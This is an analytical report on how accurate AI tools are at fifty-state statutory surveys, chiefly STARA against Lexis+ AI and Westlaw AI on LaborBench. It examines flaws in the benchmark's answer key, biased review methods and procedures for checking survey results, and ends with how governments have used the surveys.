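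Thomson Reuters has also trained its own language model for legal, tax and news work, starting from the open model Qwen3.5-397B (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). It averaged 78.4 percent on ten categories of legal tests, compared with 73.3 percent for the original Qwen model and 78.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The categories include information retrieval and long research reports but not fifty-state surveys, so the gain over Qwen may not carry over to LaborBench.

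UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compares LexisNexis's new survey feature with Westlaw's. The LexisNexis feature suggests improvements to a vague question, then produces a table with summaries and linked citations. The librarians requested a survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing someone over extreme and outrageous conduct.

| Tool | Result |
|---|---|
| New LexisNexis feature | "No statutes or regulations identified" for most states |
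| Westlaw's AI survey tool | Entries for more states, but none for Mississippi |
| Westlaw's older survey tool, without generative AI | Entries for all fifty states |

As on LaborBench, Westlaw's AI tool returned more than LexisNexis's. For California, Westlaw's tool returned a note that the statutes do not define the claim, followed by a list of provisions that might be relevant, while the LexisNexis feature returned nothing. The shorter survey may be more accurate on this subject, because the claim comes mainly from court decisions and many states have no statute on it. The older Westlaw tool covered every state by using the publisher's index and a list of related terms, but UNC Law Library warns that the older tool's longer list is not necessarily more accurate or complete. The comparison used only one question, so it cannot show whether either AI tool has improved.

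### Current models

Nobody appears to have published LaborBench scores for a leading model from 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Vals AI test with 413 questions on US law. Practicing attorneys wrote the questions and listed the items that a correct answer to each must contain, nine on average. The thirteen models tested were released between February and June 2026 and could search the web and a database of court opinions. An answer passed only if it contained every item and its citations were correct.

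| Model | Fully correct | Average partial credit | Fully correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (lowest score) | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The best model's 42.9 percent does not mean it would do worse on LaborBench than the 2024 models did. A LaborBench answer is a single "yes" or "no", and guessing alone gets more than half right. A model that met each of nine independent requirements 91 percent of the time would meet all nine only about 43 percent of the time. Partial-credit scores better show how well the models handle individual points of law, and by that measure the best ones are fairly strong.

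Current models still seem to need to look up the law. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the search tools, the share of fully correct answers fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and the strongest models lost the most. However, more searching did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model, about 12 per question, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and got only 15.5 percent of questions fully correct.

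The models did worse on questions that required combining several authorities or reconciling conflicting ones. On those questions, 20.4 percent of answers were fully correct, compared with 29.9 percent on the rest. Many survey entries require this, for example when a definition in one section limits a rule in another.

A current model would probably beat the 2025 RAG scores on LaborBench, since models have improved greatly at reading legal text. It is harder to predict whether it would beat STARA's 0.83, because a model that reads better still misses any provision that the search does not find. The questions and state codes are public, so anyone could test this. The most informative test would run the same model twice, once with five retrieved sections and once with every provision of each state's unemployment law.

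## Checking the ground truth

When STARA's answer was "yes" and the DOL compilation's was "no", either could be wrong. Afane and colleagues checked some of these disagreements against the statutes and found that STARA was often right. They then reviewed all 181 apparent false positives.

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid provision missing from the compilation | 135 | 75% |
| Reasoning error by STARA | 44 | 24% |
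| Provision from the wrong state | 2 | 1% |

Changing the 135 labels to "yes" gave STARA much better scores:

| Answer key | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original compilation | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Corrected | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Precision rose most because all 135 changes turned a wrong "yes" into a correct one. By the counts reconstructed in the last section, 708 of STARA's 754 "yes" answers are now correct, up from 573. Recall barely moved because STARA's misses, about 86, stayed the same. (The paper's other count, 69, would put the corrected recall at 0.91.)

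The corrections also let us score the compilation. If 135 of its 1,647 labels were wrong, it was 92 percent accurate, the same as STARA, which made about 132 errors. The compilation omitted 135 of the 794 rules that at least one of them correctly identified, while STARA missed 86 of the 794 and wrongly reported 46 others. This comparison assumes that every "yes" in the compilation is correct and that no rule was missed by both. The review tested neither assumption.

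### Where the omissions cluster

About one in seven of the compilation's "no" answers changed. The largest group concerns the grounds on which a state can waive an overpayment. Afane and colleagues also list the states they added on six other subjects:

| Subject | States added |
|---|---|
| Pensions unconnected to the base-period job do not reduce benefits | 16 |
| Special rules for people fired over alcohol or drugs | 12 |
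| Special taxes to repay unemployment insurance loans or interest | 10 |
| Extended base period | 6 |
| Self-employment assistance | 5 |
| Part-time work search | 3 |

These account for 52 of the 135. The other 83 include the waivers and scattered cases such as West Virginia, where a statute authorizes the state to "deduct and withhold" food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. West Virginia is one of the clearest omissions because its statute uses almost the same wording as the question.

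The number of gaps varies by state. The review found none in Arizona or Kentucky, one each in several other states, including Alaska and Georgia, and nine among Michigan's 31 questions. A lawyer who relied on the compilation for Michigan would have had at least 29 percent of the answers wrong.

Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons why experts miss provisions. States use different terms for the same idea, so keyword searches miss some provisions, and the important words may be in a definition or a cross-reference. Colorado's pension exemption, for example, is only implied by a limit on which pensions count. The department's lawyers have little time to find such provisions in fifty codes.

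### What a blank cell means

One example of a wrong label concerns California's overpayment law. Section 1375 waives the debt of a blameless recipient if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", which plainly supports a "yes" for equity. But the table in the 2022 edition of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Overpayments* marks California only under "Financial Hardship" and leaves its "Equity or Good Conscience" column blank. Afane and colleagues describe the same gap in the compilation they used.

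They also count a waiver based on the employer's fault as missing, but it is less clear that this provision belongs in the table's "Employer Error" column. Section 1375 covers overpayments caused by an employer's "inducement, solicitation, or coercion", and an employer who pressures a worker to file a false claim has not made an error in the usual sense.

According to its introduction, the table also covers only "some of the reasons" for which states may waive recovery, so a blank cell does not necessarily mean that a state lacks that ground. A note below the table lists ten states, including Texas and New York, that have no waiver provisions. The department's lawyers therefore expressly support a "no" for those states, but treating a blank cell in California's row as a "no" is an assumption made when the table became a benchmark.

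The waiver table was new in 2005, when it had short descriptions instead of marks. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Overpayments* chapter from that year describes California's waiver as covering people who were not at fault and had a "change of position and extraordinary hardship". The later mark for hardship may be a summary of that description. Some other states also lost detail:

| State | Grounds described in 2005 | Grounds marked in 2022 |
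|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Agency or employer error; ability to repay also matters | Equity or good conscience |
| Louisiana | Recovery would defeat the purpose of benefits, as in extreme hardship | Equity or good conscience |

Both states are among the five that Afane and colleagues use to illustrate missing waiver grounds. The laws may have changed between 2005 and 2022, but some grounds may also have been lost when the department replaced sentences with marks. If so, the lawyers knew about these provisions and the table's format left them out. The benchmark's labels would still be wrong, but the errors would be weak evidence of how well lawyers search statutes.

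The department asks the states for corrections, but this might not catch such gaps. An official could easily approve a row in which every mark was correct without noticing that another was missing.

### A Missouri law that never took effect

One of the 135 corrections appears to be wrong. Afane and colleagues concluded that the compilation should have listed Missouri because section 288.501 of the state's code describes an "alternate base period". But the full section, in Justia's *2020 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2020), ends with an eighth subdivision that prevents the section from taking effect unless the US Secretary of Labor first certifies it under the 2009 federal stimulus act.

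That act offered states up to $7 billion to expand eligibility for unemployment benefits. A state needed an alternative base period to receive any of this money, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. But the act excluded reforms with an expiration date, and Missouri's section had one. Subdivision 7 ended the new benefits once the federal money ran out, unless the legislature renewed them.

The National Employment Law Project's *Federal Stimulus Funding Produces Unprecedented Wave of State Unemployment Insurance Reforms* (December 2009) reported that this clause in Missouri's law prevented the federal certification that the law itself required.

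Later records indicate that the approval never came:

- The Congressional Research Service (2010) reported that the federal government had to make all the incentive payments before October 1, 2011.
- Missouri is absent from the list of approved states in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization Incentive Payment State Certifications*.
- A note in the Missouri code, which Justia reproduces, states that the section was still uncertified in 2016.
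- The condition was still in the code in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Missouri Revised Statutes Title XVIII. Labor and Industrial Relations § 288.501* (2025).

The compilation was therefore right to leave Missouri out. Afane and colleagues noticed that parts of the section depended on the 2009 act but treated the "core" provision as valid anyway. A Missouri worker who relied on their answer would expect a second chance to qualify, which the state does not offer.

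Their verdict is also inconsistent with others in the same review. They rejected Wyoming because its statute does not itself give workers a second calculation. They also rejected old benefit formulas in Michigan and Indiana because those formulas no longer apply to new claims. A formula that has never applied should be rejected for the same reason.

Lexis+ AI made the same mistake about Missouri, so comparing the two systems did not reveal it. Subdivision 1 reads like any other law in force, and a system that evaluates it without subdivision 8 cannot detect the condition. A reviewer who checks only the quoted passage will make the same error.

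### Corrections that depend on a definition

The self-employment corrections depend on what counts as a self-employment assistance program. Afane and colleagues added Minnesota because its CLIMB program for entrepreneurs is "functionally equivalent" to self-employment assistance. That reading is sensible for someone who wants to start a business. But the department's lawyers may have left out CLIMB deliberately because they meant to list only programs that use the federal category.

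California and Washington are different because they had authorizing statutes but no active programs. Adding them follows the compilation's own rule only if the statutes were in force in January 2023 and had no unmet condition like Missouri's. If the department added either state in a later edition without any change in that state's law, its lawyers had probably overlooked the statute.

A few disputed cases would not affect STARA's score much. The table shows how the score would change if a second review rejected some of the 135 corrections.

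| Corrections rejected | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Missouri alone lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if half of the corrections were wrong, STARA would still score about four points higher than it did against the original compilation. So the finding that the compilation has many gaps is much more certain than any single correction.

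### A one-sided review

The review could raise STARA's score but was unlikely to lower it, because Afane and colleagues examined the cases where STARA and the compilation disagreed. They did not systematically recheck the roughly 807 questions for which both had "no", and the 573 shared "yes" answers were not disagreements either. Any mistakes in these shared answers, which make up 84 percent of the benchmark, would lower STARA's score, but the review was not designed to find them.

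Medical researchers have faced the same problem with discrepant analysis, a way of evaluating a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. The laboratory runs a further test only on patients for whom the two disagree, then uses the results to correct the record. Suppose that 100 people have an infection and that each test independently detects 80 of them:

| Result | Infected people |
|---|---|
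| Both tests positive | 64 |
| Only the new test positive | 16 |
| Only the old test positive | 16 |
| Both tests negative | 4 |

Further testing confirms that the 32 people on whom the tests disagree are infected, but the laboratory never retests the four infected people whom both tests missed. It therefore counts 96 infected people instead of 100, and concludes that the new test detects 83 percent of infections (80 out of 96) when the true figure is 80 percent. The bias is small here because both tests missed only four people, but it grows if the tests tend to miss the same people.

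Researchers who evaluate search engines reduce a related bias through pooling. They collect the top results from many systems, have people judge everything in the pool, and usually treat documents outside it as irrelevant. Each contributing system can get credit for documents that only it found, but a system outside the pool may lose credit for good results that nobody judged. The commercial tools were like systems outside the pool, because the review of LaborBench fully checked only STARA's answers.

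Afane and colleagues did check some of the commercial tools' answers. They give results for three questions (self-employment assistance, food stamp deductions and the alternative base period), and an appendix covers two more, on multi-quarter benefit formulas and voluntary contributions. The table combines all five, counting Missouri as they did.

| Tool | Apparent false positives checked | Judged correct | All apparent false positives |
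|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 13 | 5 (38%) | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 84 | 11 (13%) | 596 |

If the same shares held for the other questions, about 37 Lexis+ AI answers and 78 answers from Westlaw's tool that were counted as errors would be correct. These are rough guesses because the researchers did not choose the five questions at random. They still show that it is unfair to compare STARA's corrected 0.92 with the commercial tools' uncorrected 0.64 and 0.58.

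Guha and colleagues describe a similar problem with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Google prompted its Gemini model in a nonstandard way and reported a higher score than GPT-4's. When both models were tested under standard conditions, GPT-4 scored higher. Correcting the answer key for only one system can likewise create or enlarge a lead.

Afane and colleagues had practical reasons to concentrate on STARA. It was feasible to check 181 answers but not the 596 long answers from Westlaw's tool, most of which were probably wrong. Checking a random sample from each system would have reduced the work and produced comparable estimates for all three.

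### How far the new labels could move the scores

Simple arithmetic limits how much the 135 corrections could change any system's accuracy. Each new label turns one right answer into a wrong one or one wrong answer into a right one. Across 1,647 questions, 135 changes can therefore move a score by at most 8.2 percentage points:

135 ÷ 1,647 = 0.082

A system that always answers "yes" would gain the full 8.2 points, and one that always answers "no" would lose them. STARA gains the full amount because it answered "yes" to all 135. Lexis+ AI can gain at most 3.6 points because it has only 97 apparent false positives, so at most 97 of the new labels could raise its score and at least 38 must lower it.

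| System | Original accuracy | Lowest possible with new labels | Highest possible with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The table uses the reconstructed accuracy for STARA and assumes that Westlaw's tool answered all 1,647 questions.

STARA stays well ahead in every case, but these corrections could not have reduced its lead, because no rival can gain more from them than STARA does. A better test is whether errors elsewhere in the compilation could erase its original 19-point lead over Lexis+ AI, which seems very unlikely. That lead is about 313 answers, and correcting a label on a question where the two systems disagree changes it by two. A review would therefore need to find about 157 more errors, all on questions where Lexis+ AI was right and STARA was wrong.

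The order of the two commercial tools is much less certain. Westlaw's tool usually answers "yes", so changing labels from "no" to "yes" tends to raise its score and lower that of Lexis+ AI. On the first three questions in the review, the researchers accepted seven of STARA's findings. Westlaw's tool appears to have made five of the same findings and Lexis+ AI three. If those proportions held for all 135, Lexis+ AI would fall to about 0.63 and Westlaw's tool would rise to about 0.61 or 0.62. Seven cases are too few to rank the tools, but the six-point gap between them could largely disappear.

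### Scoring against an incomplete list

Surani and colleagues handled incomplete answer keys differently in STARA's earlier surveys. They measured recall on the known items and precision on a random sample of results, so a valid result missing from the key did not count as an error.

This way of measuring recall works with an incomplete list, as long as the known items are representative of all the items, including those nobody has found yet. If STARA's results include 90 percent of a representative set, it has probably found about 90 percent of the total.

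The same approach would work for LaborBench. The compilation's "yes" answers already give a recall of 0.87. For precision, reviewers could read a random 50 of STARA's 754 "yes" answers instead of all 181 disagreements. If 47 were correct, the estimate would be 0.94, with a plausible range of about 0.84 to 0.98. That is less exact than a full review, but it takes less than a third of the reading. The sample would also include some "yes" answers that STARA shares with the compilation, which the actual review skipped. Checking Westlaw's tool this way would take no more work, because the sample size doesn't depend on how many errors a system makes.

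The recall estimate's weak point is its assumption that the known items are representative. If STARA's keyword filters miss the same provisions that the people who made the lists missed, true recall is lower than the estimate.

### Estimating what both missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many rules both STARA and the compilation missed. Suppose ecologists mark 100 fish from a lake, release them, and later catch 50, ten of them marked. The marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so the lake probably has about 500 fish.

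Here, the first catch is the compilation's 659 "yes" answers and the second is STARA's 708 valid ones. They have 573 in common, so the estimated total is:

659 × 708 ÷ 573 ≈ 814

The two lists together contain 794 rules (659 + 708 − 573), so the estimate implies that about 20 more rules are on neither list. Counting them would lower STARA's corrected accuracy from 0.92 to 0.91 and its recall from 0.89 to 0.87.

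The calculation relies on four assumptions:

1. Both lists cover the same sources of law on the same date.
2. Every entry on both lists is correct.
3. Whether the lawyers found a rule has no bearing on whether STARA found it.
4. All rules are about equally easy to find.

Each of these assumptions is doubtful. The compilation includes regulations and agency policies that STARA did not search, and at least one entry is wrong, as the Missouri example shows. The last two assumptions matter most, because a provision that is oddly worded or hidden in a definition may be hard for both a lawyer and a keyword filter to find.

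A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. The table splits the rules into an easy group and a hard group, keeps the actual totals for the first three columns, and applies the same formula to each group.

| Rules | Found by both | Only STARA | Only the compilation | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 533 | 65 | 46 | 6 |
| Hard | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 573 | 135 | 86 | 76 |

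The estimate rises from 20 to 76 even though the observed totals are the same. With 76 rules missed by both, STARA's accuracy would be about 0.87. The actual number could be higher or lower, since nobody knows how the rules divide by difficulty.

Some differences between the lists bias the estimate in the other direction. Many of STARA's misses concern part-time work searches and nonprofit coverage, while the compilation's largest group of gaps concerns waivers. If each list tends to cover what the other misses, few rules will be missing from both. Rules that exist only in regulations also make the overlap look smaller and the estimated total larger than they would be for statutes alone. Still, gaps common to both lists are the greater concern because neither list can reveal them.

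The method can fail badly, as in the survey of federal crimes. STARA missed about three crimes on the 2019 list and found 514 new ones, so the same calculation implies that both missed only about one crime in the US Code. More likely, both searches missed many of the same unusually worded crimes.

### A fairer review

A small change in procedure would make the corrected scores much more reliable. The reviewers of STARA's answers knew which system had produced them. Even a careful reviewer may read a borderline provision more generously when a "yes" supports the system under study. A fairer review would have five steps:

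1. Write the rules before looking at any answers. They should settle whether to count statutes with unmet conditions, inactive programs and equivalents under other names. Missouri and Minnesota would then get the same treatment whichever system found them.
2. Combine the disputed answers from every system and remove the systems' names. For a tool with hundreds of disputed answers, take a random sample. A sample of 150 from Westlaw's 596 would estimate the share of valid answers to within about five or six percentage points.
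3. Have two lawyers judge each answer separately, reading the whole section and any notes on when it takes effect. A third lawyer should settle disagreements. Guha and colleagues point out that legal benchmarks often need several trained reviewers for this reason, although it adds to the cost.
4. Check a random sample of the answers on which the systems and the compilation agree. A shared "no" takes the most work because there is no cited provision to read, so the reviewer has to search the state's law from the beginning.
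5. Rescore every system with the same corrected key, and publish the reason and citation for each change. The department's lawyers could then confirm or dispute the changes.

Reviewing a sample of 200 of the 807 shared "no" answers would help show which estimate of the missed rules is closer. If STARA and the compilation both missed the same 20 rules, reviewers should find about five of them in the sample, and if they missed 76, about 19. Finding none would suggest that they missed no more than about a dozen.

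## Verifying a survey before relying on it

At STARA's accuracy of 92 percent, measured against the corrected answers, a fifty-state survey would still have wrong answers for about four states, and the finished list would not show which ones. How hard the errors are to find depends on whether they cluster in certain questions and whether they are wrong "yes" or wrong "no" answers.

### The risk in one survey

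If each answer independently had a 92 percent chance of being right, the chance that all fifty were right would be:

0.92^50 ≈ 0.015

Only about 1.5 percent of surveys would be entirely correct. But errors are not independent, because one flaw in a question or a keyword filter can cause mistakes in many states at once. STARA's results on five LaborBench questions vary widely:

| Question | STARA's wrong answers |
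|---|---|
| Self-employment assistance | 1 |
| Alternative base period (counting Missouri as wrong) | 5 |
| Voluntary contributions | 5 |
| Part-time work search and nonprofit coverage | 24 misses between the two |

Suppose someone runs forty surveys. In thirty, the system gets 1 percent of states wrong, and in the other ten it gets 29 percent wrong. The average accuracy is still 92 percent, but about 18 of the forty surveys would be entirely correct, compared with fewer than one if errors were independent. Each of the ten hard surveys would have about 14 or 15 wrong states. Clustering therefore makes both perfect and very bad surveys more common, and a user has to test their particular question to learn which kind they have.

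### Why "yes" and "no" need different checks

On the corrected figures, about 6 percent of STARA's "yes" answers and 10 percent of its "no" answers are wrong. (The lower of the two published counts of misses would make the second figure 8 percent.) These shares also depend on how many states have the rule. STARA missed about 11 percent of the true cases and wrongly reported a rule in about 5 percent of the others. At those rates, three surveys would look like this:

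| States that have the rule | Wrong "yes" answers | Wrong "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 39 |
| 25 | 1 of 24 | 3 of 26 |
| 40 | 0 or 1 of 36 | 4 of 14 |

A survey's less common answer needs the closest check, whether that is the few states reported to lack a rule or the few reported to have one.

Reading the citations can correct a wrong "yes", but checking a "no" takes a second search. In the middle row, reading the citations alone would remove the one wrong "yes" but leave three states missing. If errors were independent, the chance that the whole survey was right would rise only from 1.5 percent to about 6 percent.

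### A checking procedure

1. Fix the question and the date, with rules for provisions that are inactive, conditional or out of date.
2. Run the system on states whose answers are already known.
3. Read every provision cited for a "yes".
4. Recheck a sample of the "no" answers, or all of them if there are only a few dozen.
5. Search again by a different method and read whatever it adds.
6. Record the source, the date and any doubts for each entry.

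These steps apply to any survey tool. Stanford RegLab offers STARA only in a closed beta for policymakers and researchers, so most people will have to use another tool.

### Testing on known answers

The largest published STARA survey shows what the second step can reveal. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, searched the statutes of all fifty states for reports that executive agencies must write. They identified 41,925 provisions that may require 47,305 reports. California keeps its own database of required reports, so the researchers compared it with STARA's results for that state:

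| Reports in California's database | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports based on statutes | 2,124 |
| Section missing from the researchers' copy of the code | 77 |
| Outside the survey's definition, such as reports by local governments | 216 |
| Lost to the keyword filter | 27 |
| Rejected by the model | 115 |
| Found | 1,689 |

STARA found 92 percent of the 1,831 reports that were in the code and within the definition. Knowing why it missed the rest is more useful than the total because each kind of miss has a different remedy. The filter passed any section with a term such as "submit", "report" or "plan", and it lost few reports. Most of the model's rejections depended on what counts as a report. The researchers had narrowed the definition because state officials had objected that earlier versions returned too much routine paperwork. With a wider definition, STARA found 97 percent, but more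 of its results were wrong.

The 92 percent leaves out the 77 reports whose sections were missing from the copy of the code. If all 77 were still required, the survey found 89 percent of what a user would want. Recall could also be lower in other states. Pennsylvania, for example, has never moved some of its laws into its official code, and Ho and colleagues warn that STARA may do worse on those laws.

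Few survey questions have a database of known answers, but a user can usually establish the answers for ten states by hand. A perfect score on ten states is weak evidence of accuracy, since a system that is right only 74 percent of the time would get one in about one test out of twenty. The test is better at exposing a badly written question, especially if it includes states with unusual drafting and some where the answer is "no". Running the test twice would also show whether the answers are stable. When Afane and colleagues repeated questions to Lexis+ AI in another query mode, half of the answers changed.

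### Reading the citations

Different errors need different checks. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains this for court cases. Looking up a citation exposes a case that doesn't exist, but only a careful reading shows whether a real case supports the point. Finding out whether a later decision overturned the case takes a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated it. Statutes need a similar set of checks:

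| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The provision does not exist | 121 federal provisions cited by Westlaw's tool | Looking up the citation |
| The provision contains a different rule | Kentucky's extended base period | Reading the whole section |
| The provision is not in effect | Missouri's alternate base period | Reading its conditions and the notes on when it takes effect |
| A court has struck the provision down | New York's report on "subversive" teachers | Checking court decisions |

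The New York provision is still in the state's code, although the US Supreme Court found it unconstitutional in 1967. A legislature can also repeal a duty through a different section of the code. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such a repeal because it extracts details from one section at a time. A reviewer who reads only the cited section would miss it too.

A survey of one code can have thousands of entries, too many to read in full, so Surani and colleagues checked random samples of 50. In the sample of federal crimes, 49 entries were correct. If only 89 percent of all the entries were correct, a sample of 50 would have at least 49 correct entries about 2 percent of the time, so the true precision is unlikely to be that low. Applying the same test to high values gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 90 percent to almost 100 percent.

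| Correct entries in the sample | Share correct | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 98% | about 90% to almost 100% |
| 196 of 200 | 98% | about 95% to 99% |

Checking four times as many entries roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. The extra work matters more for a long list. For a list of 47,305 reports, finding 49 of 50 sampled entries correct would be consistent with anywhere from a few dozen to about 5,000 wrong entries in the full list.

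### How the format of an answer affects the work

Long answers take longer to check, as Afane and colleagues show with a question about deducting food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. STARA's two-sentence answer for Alabama cites one section and quotes the words that authorize the deduction, so a reviewer can confirm it by finding those words in the statute.

Westlaw's wrong answer for Alaska has four numbered paragraphs, and a reviewer has to read the provision cited in each one to discover that none authorizes the deduction. This shows only that the cited provisions don't support the answer, so the reviewer still has to search Alaska's law to establish that the correct answer is "no".

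The extra reading adds up across fifty states. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" to about three-quarters of LaborBench questions, or about 38 states in a typical survey. If each answer cited four provisions, checking them at five minutes per provision would take nearly 13 hours. STARA would report about 23 states, and checking one provision for each at the same pace would take about two hours. These times are only illustrative because real answers vary in length.

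A short answer can be wrong or badly supported. Lexis+ AI listed three states that allow the deduction, and Afane and colleagues counted all three as correct. But the New Hampshire entry cites a provision on self-employment assistance and says the provision "does not explicitly address SNAP overissuances", the formal term for food stamp overpayments. A program that compares only "yes" and "no" would give that entry full credit.

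A survey entry is easiest to check when it gives the answer, one citation and the exact words that decide the question. If the answer is "no", including the closest provision and the reason for rejecting it would give the reviewer a place to start.

### Checking the "no" answers

Sampling works less well for a fifty-state survey than for a long list, because a few missed states can easily fall outside the sample. Suppose that a survey has 27 "no" answers and a reviewer rechecks some of them at random, finding no mistakes:

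| "No" answers rechecked | Wrong answers that could plausibly remain |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 5 |
| 20 | up to 2 |
| 27 | 0, if the reviewer made no mistakes |

With three wrong answers among the 27, a sample of ten would miss all of them 23 percent of the time. A small sample is still a quick way to find a serious problem. If one of the ten is wrong, the reviewer should recheck the rest.

The second search should differ from the first in whatever is most likely to have caused the misses. If the first used a keyword filter, the second could have a model read each state's whole unemployment law. A different product may help less than expected. On voluntary contributions, STARA and Westlaw's tool each missed four of the 28 states in the DOL compilation:

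| System | States missed |
|---|---|
| STARA | Louisiana, Michigan, New Mexico, New York |
| Westlaw AI | Kansas, Michigan, New York, West Virginia |

STARA and Westlaw's tool together found 26 of the 28. Both missed Michigan and New York, though if their misses were independent, they would have shared fewer than one on average. A STARA user who also ran Westlaw's tool would have found Louisiana and New Mexico, but would have had to reject as many as 16 wrong answers.

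On the alternative base period, Westlaw's tool answered "yes" for all 13 states where STARA had answered "no". Three of the 13 are in the compilation, so the tool found the three that STARA had missed. But a reviewer would still have had to check all 13 states, so the second search saved no work.

### Recording sources and doubts

Readers of a survey need to know which version of each code the system searched. Ho and colleagues used 2024 codes for most states, a 2023 code for Oregon, and codes current to January 1, 2025 for Illinois, Kentucky and Massachusetts. From those dates, readers can tell that a law passed in 2025 would not appear.

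Doubts also belong in the record, because a bare "yes" or "no" would leave the next reader to rediscover them. An entry for Missouri's alternate base period could read "enacted, never took effect", and one for Minnesota's CLIMB program could read "equivalent program under another name".

### Comparison with people

People also miss provisions, so a checked AI survey should be compared with a manual one. In the San Francisco test, the two city employees found 21 and 30 of the 35 known bodies, but only between one and eight of 24 possible additions to the city's list. Their task was also easier than a search from scratch, because they received only sections that contained relevant keywords.

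The estimate of about $3,000 for a full manual review assumes that the employees would keep finding 11 to 17 bodies an hour until they had about 145. Surani and colleagues took the hourly pay rate from job postings for city attorneys. The rate works out to at least $220 an hour, which seems high for salary alone. They point out that finding the last few bodies could take much longer than finding the first.

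STARA's $0.86 cost covers only computing and leaves out most of the human work. Checking its 144 entries at five minutes each would take 12 hours and cost about $2,600 at the same rate, nearly as much as the manual search. At two minutes each, the cost would be about $1,100. Someone also has to define the question, prepare the statutory code and merge duplicate entries. Ho and colleagues spent months converting the fifty state codes to a consistent format, although later surveys can reuse that work.

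The money saved on a single careful survey may therefore be modest. The larger gain in San Francisco was completeness. STARA found every known body in the full search, while both employees missed some in their part of the code.

### What governments have done with the surveys

San Francisco used the list of commissions for a task force that voters had created to recommend which bodies to change, combine or abolish. It then used STARA to find reports that city law requires. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) gives the results:

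| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Found by STARA | 528 |
| Open to amendment by ordinance | 488 |
| Proposed for deletion | 140 |
| Proposed for modification | 34 |
| Left unchanged | 314 |

City departments reviewed the list before the City Attorney proposed any changes. One obsolete requirement was to report every two years on newspaper racks that the city had already removed. The departments kept nearly two-thirds of the reports they could have changed, including those on spending from city bonds. The survey could identify required reports, but people who knew the programs had to decide whether anyone still needed them.

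The resulting ordinance was hard for others to check. *San Francisco supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Board of Supervisors postponed its vote in June 2026. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, had warned that the official summary left out some changes, and that she and a member of her staff had trouble finding others in the text. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to work out what the ordinance would do.

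The board passed the ordinance in July by a vote of 7 to 4, according to Mission Local (2026). Amendments had restored several reports, including one on sexual harassment and one that gives the city's Department on the Status of Women data on domestic violence. Opponents still objected to auditing the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The disputes were about policy and the size of the bill, not about whether STARA had read the code correctly. A table listing each change with its section and reason would have made the bill easier to review.

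State governments have started similar projects. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered agencies to review outdated rules, reports and fees. A state official quoted in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) credits STARA with turning the statutes into data that agency staff can review. California is using STARA's results to replace some paper reports with online dashboards. Four Maryland agencies reviewed their own reporting duties and recommended removing nearly 20 percent of them.

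Some state agencies preferred a short list with few wrong entries because they had little time to review it, while others wanted a longer list that was less likely to miss anything. Ho and colleagues adjusted the filters and definitions to suit each agency. They offer their public fifty-state list as a starting point for agencies' own reviews.
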